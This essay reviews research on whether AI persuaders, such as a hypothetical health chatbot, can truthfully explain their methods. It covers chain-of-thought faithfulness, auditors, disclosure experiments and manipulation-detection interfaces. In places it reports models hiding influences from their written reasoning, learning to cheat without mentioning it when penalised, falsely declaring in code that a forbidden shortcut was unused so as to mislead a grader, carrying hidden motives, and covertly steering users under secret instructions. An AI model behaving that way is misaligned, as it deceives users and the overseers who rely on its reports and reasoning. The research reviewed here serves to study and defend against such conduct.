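Early evidence gave little reason to trust models' explanations of their own answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote out reasons for choosing it. Of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read, only one mentioned the pattern.

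Those models are long obsolete, and their successors write out lengthy reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether that reasoning explained the models' answers more accurately. It added hints to quiz questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

More recent models do mention hints, but often only in reasoning that a user would not see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the final answer did not acknowledge the hint. In 11.8 per cent, neither the answer nor the reasoning before it did. *Lie to Me* (2026) used a rough keyword count and found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning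 but in none of its answers. If Ana's chatbot is like that, a health service that keeps the reasoning could learn a good deal that the chatbot never tells her.

Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can carry a hint's influence to the answer without naming the hint, so leaving it out doesn't prove that the reasoning was a sham. This is a good defence of the reasoning as evidence for researchers, who can alter it and see what changes, but it helps Ana less. If her father's death had shaped the reasoning throughout but was never mentioned, reading it would not tell her what she wanted to know.

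A model can also misdescribe its own method when it has no reason to hide anything. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but had learned to add some other way in training, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method. A chatbot trained on a great deal of text about persuasion could similarly give Ana a textbook account of how doctors reassure patients, even if it had persuaded her some other way.

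Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that one training run had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, had already described the same pattern in a deliberate experiment, in which a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. Similarly, if a health service punished its chatbot for writing "bring up her father, grief will help", the chatbot could learn to keep bringing up her father without writing down why.

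These results come from quizzes, arithmetic and training tasks rather than persuasion. In those tasks, researchers can often remove the suspected influence and see whether the answer changes. The results show that a fluent account of a model's reasons can be wrong, but not how often a persuader's account of its methods would be wrong.

### Teaching models to describe themselves

There is a better case for self-explanation than the hint tests suggest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

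score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score would be 9 ÷ 30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models tested scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their self-explanations were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. So on these tasks the models explained themselves better than an informed outsider did, which Nisbett and Wilson's subjects often failed to do.

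Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to the principle it had given.

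It is unclear whether the problem will fade as models grow. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could propose a change to a text that would change their own verdict on it. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did better within two families of open models, but they found no clear trend among the leading commercial models, so size may help mainly up to a modest level of ability.

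Training a model to explain itself helps more directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions, recorded how a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered with and without them, and trained a copy of it to predict the difference. They also trained the copy to predict what would happen if they replaced part of the network's internal activity with activity from another sentence. For comparison, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen.

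| Who explains Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint, exactly right | Effect of changing internal activity, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9 per cent | 5.0 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 per cent | 54.1 per cent |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 per cent | 64.0 per cent |

A health service could try this on its chatbot by deleting the father's death from thousands of practice records, rerunning the conversations, and training the chatbot to predict which of its messages would change. That might give Ana a decent account of selection, or why the chatbot wrote what it did. It wouldn't show how the messages affected her, because nobody can repeat the conversation with Ana as she was before it. Li and colleagues also warn that a model that better understands its own workings might be better at deceiving people, and that in high-stakes uses someone must always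 check its self-descriptions by more rigorous methods.

Another approach draws explanations from the model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model reports. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn the numbers that make up its internal activity into a paragraph of English, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the paragraph. More accurate reconstructions scored higher, and the rebuilt numbers captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. In one case, a model told not to use a certain programming shortcut used it anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Nothing the model wrote explained why, but the paragraphs generated from its activity described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading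 the work.

The paragraphs also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training did not reduce them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust recurring themes more than single claims, and they concede that the translating model is itself a black box. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a text can score well by allowing a reconstruction without reporting how the model reached its decision, just as a passport number can identify a traveller without describing her.

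Asking the translator whether it is sure wouldn't help much. Related systems called activation oracles answer questions about another model's internal activity, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to whether they are right. This research, too, has not yet been applied to a chatbot persuading a patient.

### Explanations that persuade

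Even if all of this works and the chatbot can describe its methods accurately, Ana would still have to rely on it to do so. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how persuasive AI might develop, points out that developers can easily find out whether a system has persuaded people by asking them. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats. Checking whether an explanation is correct has no equally easy method. In a future the essay imagines, the law requires AI to explain itself but doesn't define a correct explanation, so companies train their systems to produce reasons that sound plausible.

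*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how people respond to a model's explanations. The 320 participants judged either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Each person made 20 judgments with the help of predictions by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the predictions, while others also saw explanations that the researchers had told the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

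The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. They did make people follow the AI more, though the increase was statistically clear only for the *neutral* explanations. The extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people's willingness to follow the AI rose at least as much when it was wrong as when it was right. This fits the unchanged accuracy, because people agreed with the AI more without getting better at telling when they should.

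The explanations in this experiment concerned a prediction about a stranger. No participant was first persuaded of something and then asked to approve of the method, so the result applies to Ana only by analogy. The explanations were also written in good faith. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. Because the neutral tone worked best, telling the chatbot to explain itself in that tone would be a poor safeguard.

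This creates a circle. The full-knowledge test uses Ana's endorsement to decide whether the chatbot's influence was legitimate. But if the chatbot is skilled enough to get her endorsement whether or not its methods deserve it, then getting it proves nothing. A little arithmetic shows how quickly the evidence drains away. Call a method acceptable if Ana would endorse it with full knowledge, and suppose that before hearing her verdict, an observer thinks there is an even chance that it is. By Bayes's rule, the chance after she endorses it is

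P(acceptable | endorsed) = a ÷ (a + b)

where a is the chance that she endorses an acceptable method after the explanation, and b the chance that she endorses an unacceptable one.

| Explanation | a | b | Chance the method is acceptable, given that she endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her tell good methods from bad | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Leans towards approval | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
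| Wins approval regardless | 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 50 per cent |

She is most likely to approve in the last row, but her approval there is not evidence for or against the chatbot. Its method may still be decent.

### Williams's principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams identified a circle like this in politics. In an essay collected in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he asks what separates a legitimate state from a gang that has seized power. The state must justify its power to the people it rules, and it matters whether they accept the justification. But their acceptance doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced it. Williams calls this the critical theory principle, after the tradition of social criticism that inspired it. If a regime controls the schools and jails its critics, and its subjects agree that the regime is good for them, their agreement does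 nothing to justify it.

An earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), applies the idea to beliefs by asking whether people would give one up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. This is very close to the full-knowledge test. Together, the two versions create a problem for that test, because Ana would have to judge the influence by understanding where her belief came from, and then discount her judgment if the influence had produced that judgment too.

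Taken literally, the principle doesn't apply to her, because nobody has threatened her and she can close the chat. Whether it extends to persuasion depends on *why* coercion spoils acceptance. If the reason is that forcing people is wrong, the principle covers only force. But it would be odd if a regime could fix the problem by replacing its jails with a drug in the water that made people content. Coercion seems to spoil acceptance because the regime would have got it however bad its justification was. When persuasion would also have worked however bad the justification was, it spoils acceptance in the same way.

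Applied carelessly, the principle would discredit nearly everything people believe. A mathematics teacher persuades her pupils that a proof is a good reason to believe a theorem partly by proving theorems to them. Her pupils accept her methods because of those same methods, but their acceptance still counts for something, because her proofs don't work nearly as well for false theorems and a pupil who follows a faulty proof can find the mistake. So the principle should discount Ana's endorsement only as far as the chatbot could have got it without deserving it, which is the quantity b in the arithmetic above. For a clumsy persuader, b may be small. A superhuman persuader is more worrying because greater skill may push b towards a, although a system could also be superhuman by being unusually good at finding sound arguments.

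Williams admits that it is hard to decide what counts as acceptance "produced by" power. An experiment could give a partial answer. The health service could have the chatbot explain its methods to 100 patients and a pharmacist explain the same methods to another 100. If 80 patients endorse the methods after hearing from the chatbot and only 50 after hearing from the pharmacist, much of the approval depends on who explains them. But the experiment can't show which group judged better, because the pharmacist may have explained the methods badly.

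The health service that runs the chatbot also has ordinary power over Ana, because it decides on her appointments and prescriptions. If she approves of the conversation partly because she fears that complaining will affect her care, Williams's principle would apply to her almost as he wrote it, even if the chatbot were bad at persuading.

### A disclosure written in advance

One way to avoid this circularity is to fix the explanation before the conversation begins. If the health service publishes an account of the chatbot's aims, instructions and usual strategies, the chatbot can't adjust it to Ana's mood or to what she has just said. She can also read it before the chatbot can influence her.

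This removes only the tailoring, because a system could still have written the notice, or chosen it from a hundred versions because it won the most approval from other patients. A notice written in advance also can't explain why the chatbot asked about Ana's mother on a particular evening. There may not even be a plan for the notice to describe. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examined five models in everyday conversations that didn't call for persuasion, and found that the models used persuasive strategies in virtually all of these conversations. A health service could therefore honestly but wrongly announce that its chatbot only gives information.

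An advance notice is much stronger when it states limits. Someone can check a promise like "The chatbot will never mention a relative's death" by searching the transcripts, without understanding how a superhuman persuader thinks. But the people who write the limits have to think of them beforehand. A chatbot barred from mentioning a user's dead father could still evoke her grief by asking about the house she grew up in.

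### A separate explainer

The health service could instead give the job of explaining to a different system that has no stake in whether Ana takes the drug. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of something like this, using an interface called DISARM. Unlike most research on self-explanation, this test concerns persuasion.

The researchers recruited 488 people who wanted advice on everyday topics, such as managing their money. Each person chatted with an AI agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For 238 of them, DISARM displayed a notice after the agent's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.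 Clicking on the reply highlighted the suspect phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be working on the reader, and revealed the hidden incentive behind it. Participants could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label, from a corner of the screen.

Before and after the chat, everyone rated, from 0 to 100, a statement that the agent was trying to make them believe. People without the DISARM interface moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal, and people with it moved 3.3, a reduction of 78 per cent. Trust in the agent's good intentions averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale without the interface and 3.5 with it. Most people still didn't confront the agent. They carried on with the conversation in 40.5 per cent of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than one in twenty.

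The explanations that DISARM displayed came from the persuader itself. Before each reply, the agent had to choose at most one tactic and one incentive from a list, and DISARM showed that choice. Smith and colleagues had first tried to label the replies independently. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against their labels, hardly better than chance, and they gave up on this approach. Neither the researchers nor the language model could reliably tell what the agent was doing, even though it was a small commercial model using tactics from a list of 17.

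Results were better in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), where a version of ChatGPT labelled the persuasion strategies in conversations sentence by sentence. One of the researchers judged 88 per cent of a sample of 210 labels to be correct. The figures aren't really comparable. In two of the three settings about half of the sentences contained no strategy, and those are presumably easy to label. It is also easier to agree with an existing label than to choose the same one independently. Still, the contrast suggests that recognising ordinary persuasion may be a good deal easier than recognising manipulation.

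DISARM also leaves open whether people understood the manipulation or just believed the tags. Every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted if DISARM had put the same tags on honest advice. If they would have backed away from honest advice too, the interface was a second persuader whose tags happened to be right. None of the 12 participants in the pilot interviews rejected a tag outright, which is what one would expect if the tags were accurate, but also if people accept whatever tags they see.

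Ana needs an explainer that both understands the chatbot and is independent of it, and it is hard to find one that is both. In the experiments on self-explanation, models explained themselves better than outsiders could. The system best placed to explain the chatbot is therefore the chatbot itself or a close copy, which may share its faults. An outside explainer weaker than the chatbot could be persuaded by the words it has to read and explain, since models can also be talked out of correct answers.

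Making the auditor more capable than the persuader doesn't seem to be enough to reveal the persuader's motives. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and had a newer, more capable model look for it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time with older tools, and 12 to 15 per cent of the time when it could also read translations of the target's internal activity. If separate attempts were independent, five of them at 15 per cent each would have a 56 per cent chance of finding the motive at least once, but whoever commissioned them would have no obvious way of telling which of the five reports to believe.

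Tests like this offer a way to check how reliable an explainer is. The health service could build chatbots that use known tricks, measure how many the explainer catches and how often it reports tricks in a chatbot that uses none, and publish both figures. Ana would then have an independent reason to trust the explainer. But the figures would cover only tricks that the testers could invent, and a superhuman persuader might find others.

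### Explainers who disagree

Ana might do better with two explainers, one defending the chatbot's methods and one attacking them. Neither would need to be neutral. If the defender left out the messages about her father, the attacker would have a strong reason to mention them, so Ana would no longer have to guess what was missing.

The arrangement works if it is easier to argue for the truth than against it, and there is some evidence that it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) classified the strategies in 3,563 persuasive conversations. Models arguing for true answers were more likely to use mathematics and appeals to general principles, while models assigned to false ones made false claims in 94 per cent of their conversations, which gives an opponent many errors to point out. But those questions had right answers. In Ana's case, the attacker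 could show that the chatbot mentioned her father twice, but neither side can prove whether that was unfair, so the more skilful speaker may win.

The explainers also need to be well matched. If the defender is as good as the chatbot and the attacker is a weaker system, Ana hears a strong case and a weak one. That may be worse than hearing neither, because she will feel that she has listened to both sides. A strong persuader could also win before the debate starts. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes highly competent persuasion as getting people to trust the AI more than their other sources, even after they have been warned that it may lie. If the chatbot had already done that to Ana, she would distrust the attacker as people distrust a rival company's salesman.

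### Auditors with the prompts and logs

Auditors can compare Ana's transcript with everyone else's, which no explainer in the conversation can do. When the chatbot wrote to her on the anniversary of her father's death, she couldn't tell whether the date was a coincidence, but an auditor with the logs of 10,000 bereaved patients could. If the dates of the messages had nothing to do with the anniversaries, about 192 patients would have got theirs within three days of one (10,000 × 7 ÷ 365). If the logs show 600, it wasn't a coincidence. A method that works on many people shows up in the totals, however subtle it is in each conversation, so the auditor needn't be cleverer than the chatbot or know what happened inside its network.

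An auditor can also use logs to estimate roughly when people changed their minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly records people's stated beliefs during a conversation, along with labels for the persuader's appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. With such data, an auditor could see whether patients' willingness tends to jump after a message about a parent. The health service would have to collect this data deliberately, and patients who have to rate their willingness every few minutes may notice things they would otherwise miss.

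The logs should also include the chatbot's written reasoning, but auditors should trust it less than the record of what the chatbot did. The reasoning can omit things that influenced the chatbot, and penalising suspicious reasoning can make it less revealing without stopping the behaviour. If auditors reported every suspicious line to the developers, and the developers trained the chatbot to stop writing such lines, auditors would gradually lose the ability to detect the behaviour from the reasoning.

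Auditors, like the people who write limits in advance, can look only for what they have already thought of. They won't count anniversaries, for example, unless they already suspect that anniversaries matter. A weaker explainer can help even if it is often wrong, because it can suggest a hundred patterns for auditors to check against the logs or in an experiment. The results of those checks don't depend on how persuasive the suggestions are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly use their translations of internal activity to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

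Somebody still has to vouch for the auditors. If the health service pays them and counts Ana's agreement as a success, they have a reason to look where they won't find problems. A second body could check their work, and a third could check the second, without Ana ever reaching one she can verify herself. But the reasoning is circular because the persuader produces the approval that is supposed to vindicate it, so Ana can escape the circle without verifying everything, as long as some part of her reason for trusting the explanation comes from elsewhere. For example, she might trust a patients' association because it has taken the health service to court twice and won, a record the chatbot played no part in. She would still have to make sure that the chatbot hadn't recommended the association.

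## What people do when they are told how they are being persuaded

If someone Ana trusts honestly explained how the chatbot persuaded her, she might approve, object, or not much care. In several experiments, people have learned something about an AI that was trying to persuade them. These experiments come closer than any other evidence to the full-knowledge test, although most measured whether the AI still changed people's minds rather than whether people approved of how it did so.

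### Knowing that it is an AI

The most basic disclosure is that the persuader is a machine. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but their views moved about as much as those of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8.

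Gallegos and colleagues suggest that facts and logic may persuade people regardless of who wrote them, and that an AI label might weaken a message more if it sounded personal. If so, telling Ana that she was talking to a machine might change how she felt about the sympathy about her mother but not how she judged the stroke figures.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that was campaigning for one side. The chatbot followed the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, including an order not to reveal that its goal was to persuade. People who saw no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side. Those who saw an "AI-generated" label, on a card before the chat and on a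 banner throughout it, moved 13.1 points. The label's true effect was almost certainly smaller than 3.7 points in either direction.

One likely reason is that most people already knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 98 per cent knew this, and 29.5 per cent even remembered seeing a label. But this can't explain the earlier result from Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31 per cent of readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. Many people in that study would have learned something new from the label, yet it still made no measurable difference.

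These results bear on European law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. A health service that did only this would tell Ana something she almost certainly knew. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, the EU demands more of political advertisers, who must name the sponsor. When they use personal data to target an advertisement, they must also explain the main parameters and the logic behind the targeting. That comes close to disclosing selection, but the rule doesn't cover chatbots.

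### Knowing the aim and the instructions

A third group in the same experiment saw the label and a card that also told them the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had orders not to admit this. The card quoted the start of the instructions word for word and explained that the chatbot would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions. During the chat, the banner included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about which card they had seen.

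People who saw the disclosure moved 6.3 points, about half as far as the others. They wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no disclosure, and were about twice as likely to use phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced". Only 79 per cent of them correctly remembered the disclosure afterwards, so its effect on people who took it in may have been larger.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test the parts of the disclosure separately. People may have reacted to the aim, to the method, or to the order to hide the aim, which sounds bad whatever the method is. If Ana's health service had told its chatbot to be open about its aim, the service would have had no such order to disclose, and its disclosure might have had less effect.

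Participants in this experiment also rated whether the campaign's approach was acceptable, which is close to rating whether they endorsed it. They used a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. For someone with no prior leaning on the policy, the estimated rating was 4.85 without any disclosure and 4.46 with the full disclosure. Agreement that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them rose from about 2.6 to 3.2. The full disclosure halved the persuasion but left the average acceptability rating slightly favourable. However, the average doesn't show how many people changed from approval to disapproval, and people may expect a political campaign to be more one-sided than a health service.

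### Warnings while people are choosing

Disclosure was less effective in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books people saw to treat as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Depending on the group, the chatbot only showed sponsored books first, actively promoted them, promoted them after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels, or promoted them while hiding that it was doing so.

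| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Kept their book over $1 | Keepers who took the $1 after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4 per cent | 11.7 per cent | 133 of 402 | 10 (8 per cent) |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8 per cent | 10.7 per cent | 122 of 403 | 14 (11 per cent) |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2 per cent | 22.3 per cent | 152 of 404 | 26 (17 per cent) |
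| Active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5 per cent | 39.9 per cent | 155 of 400 | 23 (15 per cent) |
| Active persuasion, concealed | 40.7 per cent | 14.6 per cent | 154 of 403 | 24 (16 per cent) |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, though the true reduction could be as much as 15 points. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective but harder to detect. Salvi and colleagues also scored how accurately people identified the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed nothing. The average score was 17.9 per cent under active persuasion, 35.1 per cent with the warning and labels, and 9.5 per cent with concealment.

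Six in ten people who had read a warning and seen the labels still reported no steering. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to how the chatbot was talking. Their analysis of the conversations supports this. The best predictor of a sponsored choice was how the chatbot treated the *other* books, which it described with caveats or in a flat sentence. The researchers didn't control when the models used these tactics, so the analysis can't prove that the tactics caused the choices. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller knows to discount the praise for it, but has no reason to distrust the faint praise for the novel next to it. Ana would be in the same position if she knew that her chatbot favoured the drug but not that it had made exercise and a low-salt diet sound dull.

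Warnings seem to have failed in another setting too. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias before or after the task didn't help. People may find an argument harder to discount once they have written it as their own.

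### Finding out afterwards

The last two columns of the table come from a choice that participants made twice. After picking a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again.

Under active persuasion, the share of people keeping the book fell from 37.6 to 32.4 per cent. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book, 26 (17 per cent) then took the dollar. The overall drop is only about five percentage points because it is measured across all 404 people and five people switched the other way.

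Even this may understate how people reacted to learning that the chatbot had steered them, because some of the keepers had chosen books without a sponsor. If keepers chose sponsored books as often as the rest of the group, about 93 of the 152 had one. If all 26 who backed out were among those 93, 28 per cent of them gave up a book that the chatbot had pushed.

Most people who kept their book still stood by their choice, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had produced real conviction. That is hard to believe, because more than six in ten people in this group preferred a dollar to their book before they had heard anything about sponsors, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Many of them can't have wanted their book very much, however they came to choose it.

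People who had seen the warning and the labels backed out nearly as often as people who hadn't. They already knew which books were sponsored, so they must have learned something from the debriefing that mattered to them and that the labels had left out, perhaps how actively the chatbot had been steering them.

### Nudges and lessons about AI

Bovens suggested that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, which has led to many experiments. Michaelsen reviews them in *Transparency and nudging* (2024) and finds that telling people about a nudge rarely weakens it. Most of these experiments used defaults, which are options that apply unless the person changes them. Among the default experiments with real consequences, only one, by Gråd and colleagues, found a weaker effect. In that experiment, disclosure reduced the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to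 50 per cent. In a few others, disclosure made the nudge stronger.

This seems to conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, but Michaelsen gives reasons for treating the nudge experiments with caution. In several of them, about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about what they had just read. The researchers also usually stood to benefit from the nudge, for example when it encouraged people to answer extra survey questions, so participants who learned what the researchers wanted may have obliged them. People talking to a campaign's chatbot had less reason to be obliging, and most remembered the disclosure.

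People's opinion of whoever is influencing them may depend on when they find out. Some of the studies Michaelsen reviews found that people thought worse of the person behind a nudge when they learned about it afterwards, while others found no such effect when people were told in advance. If the same holds for chatbots, a user might accept a persuasive method they were told about before the conversation but resent it if they found out afterwards.

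Another approach is to teach people how such systems work in general, rather than explain one persuader. *Train Yourself as an LLM* describes a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that a reward model prefers. The 274 participants either took the tutorial or watched a video about the history of AI. Each then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no good reason, or recommended hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42 per cent lower after the tutorial than after the video. If half the people gave in after the video, for example, about 37 per cent would give in after the tutorial.

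The estimate is rough, since the true reduction could be anywhere from 4 to 65 per cent. Participants also knew that they wouldn't lose any real money. It is unclear why persuasion fell. The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. The tutorial also included examples of persuasion and manipulation, so people may have become more alert to attempts to persuade them. The charity became less persuasive, as did the AI that asked for money for nothing.

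### What a change of mind proves

These experiments measure how much influence remains after a disclosure, but Ana also needs to know whether the people who resisted were right to. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, an automated fact-check rated about 96 per cent of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the people who saw the full disclosure weren't mainly rejecting falsehoods.

They may still have had good reason to move less. A typical conversation contained seven checkable claims. Suppose that 70 per cent of the facts about a good policy count in its favour, and 30 per cent of the facts about a bad one do. Seven favourable facts picked at random would then be

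(0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁷ ≈ 376

times as likely if the policy is good. But a chatbot with orders to argue for the policy would find seven favourable facts in either case, so their all being favourable is no evidence at all. Each fact may still carry weight because of its content. So learning the aim changes how much the same true facts are worth, and moving half as far might be roughly the right response.

It might also be plain resistance. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning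 made the conversation 28 per cent less effective at correcting the belief. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

One model can hardly lean towards both parties at once, so a misleading warning led at least some people to resist a truthful chatbot. They also wrote more and argued back more. This makes it harder to interpret Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where people who knew the aim searched harder for flaws but didn't become measurably angrier. Their response looks like careful thought, but they could also have been defending a mistake.

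A fairer test would give the same kind of disclosure to people facing a persuader they should resist and to people facing one they needn't. If disclosure helps people judge, it should reduce the first persuader's influence more than the second's. The DISARM experiment included only the first kind of persuader. The LLMimic experiment included both, but with 274 people spread over three scenarios and two lessons, it was too small to answer the question.

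When someone doesn't change their mind, the reason is just as unclear. If Ana read everything about the chatbot's methods and kept taking the tablets, she might approve of how it had persuaded her, or she might not care enough to do anything about it. The influence might also be lasting. If the chatbot made her less afraid of dizziness, learning how it did so might not bring the fear back, and she would then judge the tablets without that fear. Asking only whether she still takes them wouldn't show which explanation is right.

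### Adding one level at a time

The experiments described here disclosed identity, aims, instructions and some strategy, but not selection or mechanism. A further experiment could add all the levels step by step. People would talk to a chatbot about a real decision and then answer two questions, one about whether they stood by the decision and one about whether it was acceptable to influence them in that way. The first of six groups would learn nothing more before answering. The second would learn the aim, the third the aim and the instructions, and so on through strategy, selection and mechanism. To detect a fall in approval from 60 to 55 per cent between two groups, with an 80 per cent chance of success, each group would need about

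(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

people, or roughly 9,200 in all. That is a large experiment, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited eight times as many.

Comparing groups would not show how many people change their verdict, however. Suppose 600 people in 1,000 approve once they know the strategy. When all 1,000 then learn about selection, 90 of the 600 withdraw their approval, and 80 of those who had objected now approve. Approval falls only from 60 to 59 per cent, although 170 people have changed their verdict. To count these changes, the researchers would also need to give some people the levels one after another and ask for a verdict after each.

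People sometimes change their ratings merely because someone asks again. A comparison group could therefore receive equally long but irrelevant details, such as where the servers are. If 4 people in 100 change their verdict after reading about servers and 11 in 100 after reading about selection, the details about selection probably account for about 7 of the 11. The researchers could record the last level at which the real details changed more verdicts than the irrelevant ones. They should also run the procedure with a chatbot instructed to exploit people's grief. If people approve of that chatbot as readily as of an honest one, their verdicts don't depend on the method.

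The disclosures would have to be true, and it is difficult to explain truthfully why a chatbot selected a particular message. The researchers could use a chatbot that writes several drafts and chooses among them with a ranking program built from rules the researchers can read. They could then truthfully tell a participant, "It mentioned your children because you had said you were tired." For the mechanism, they could only give the best available account and admit its gaps.

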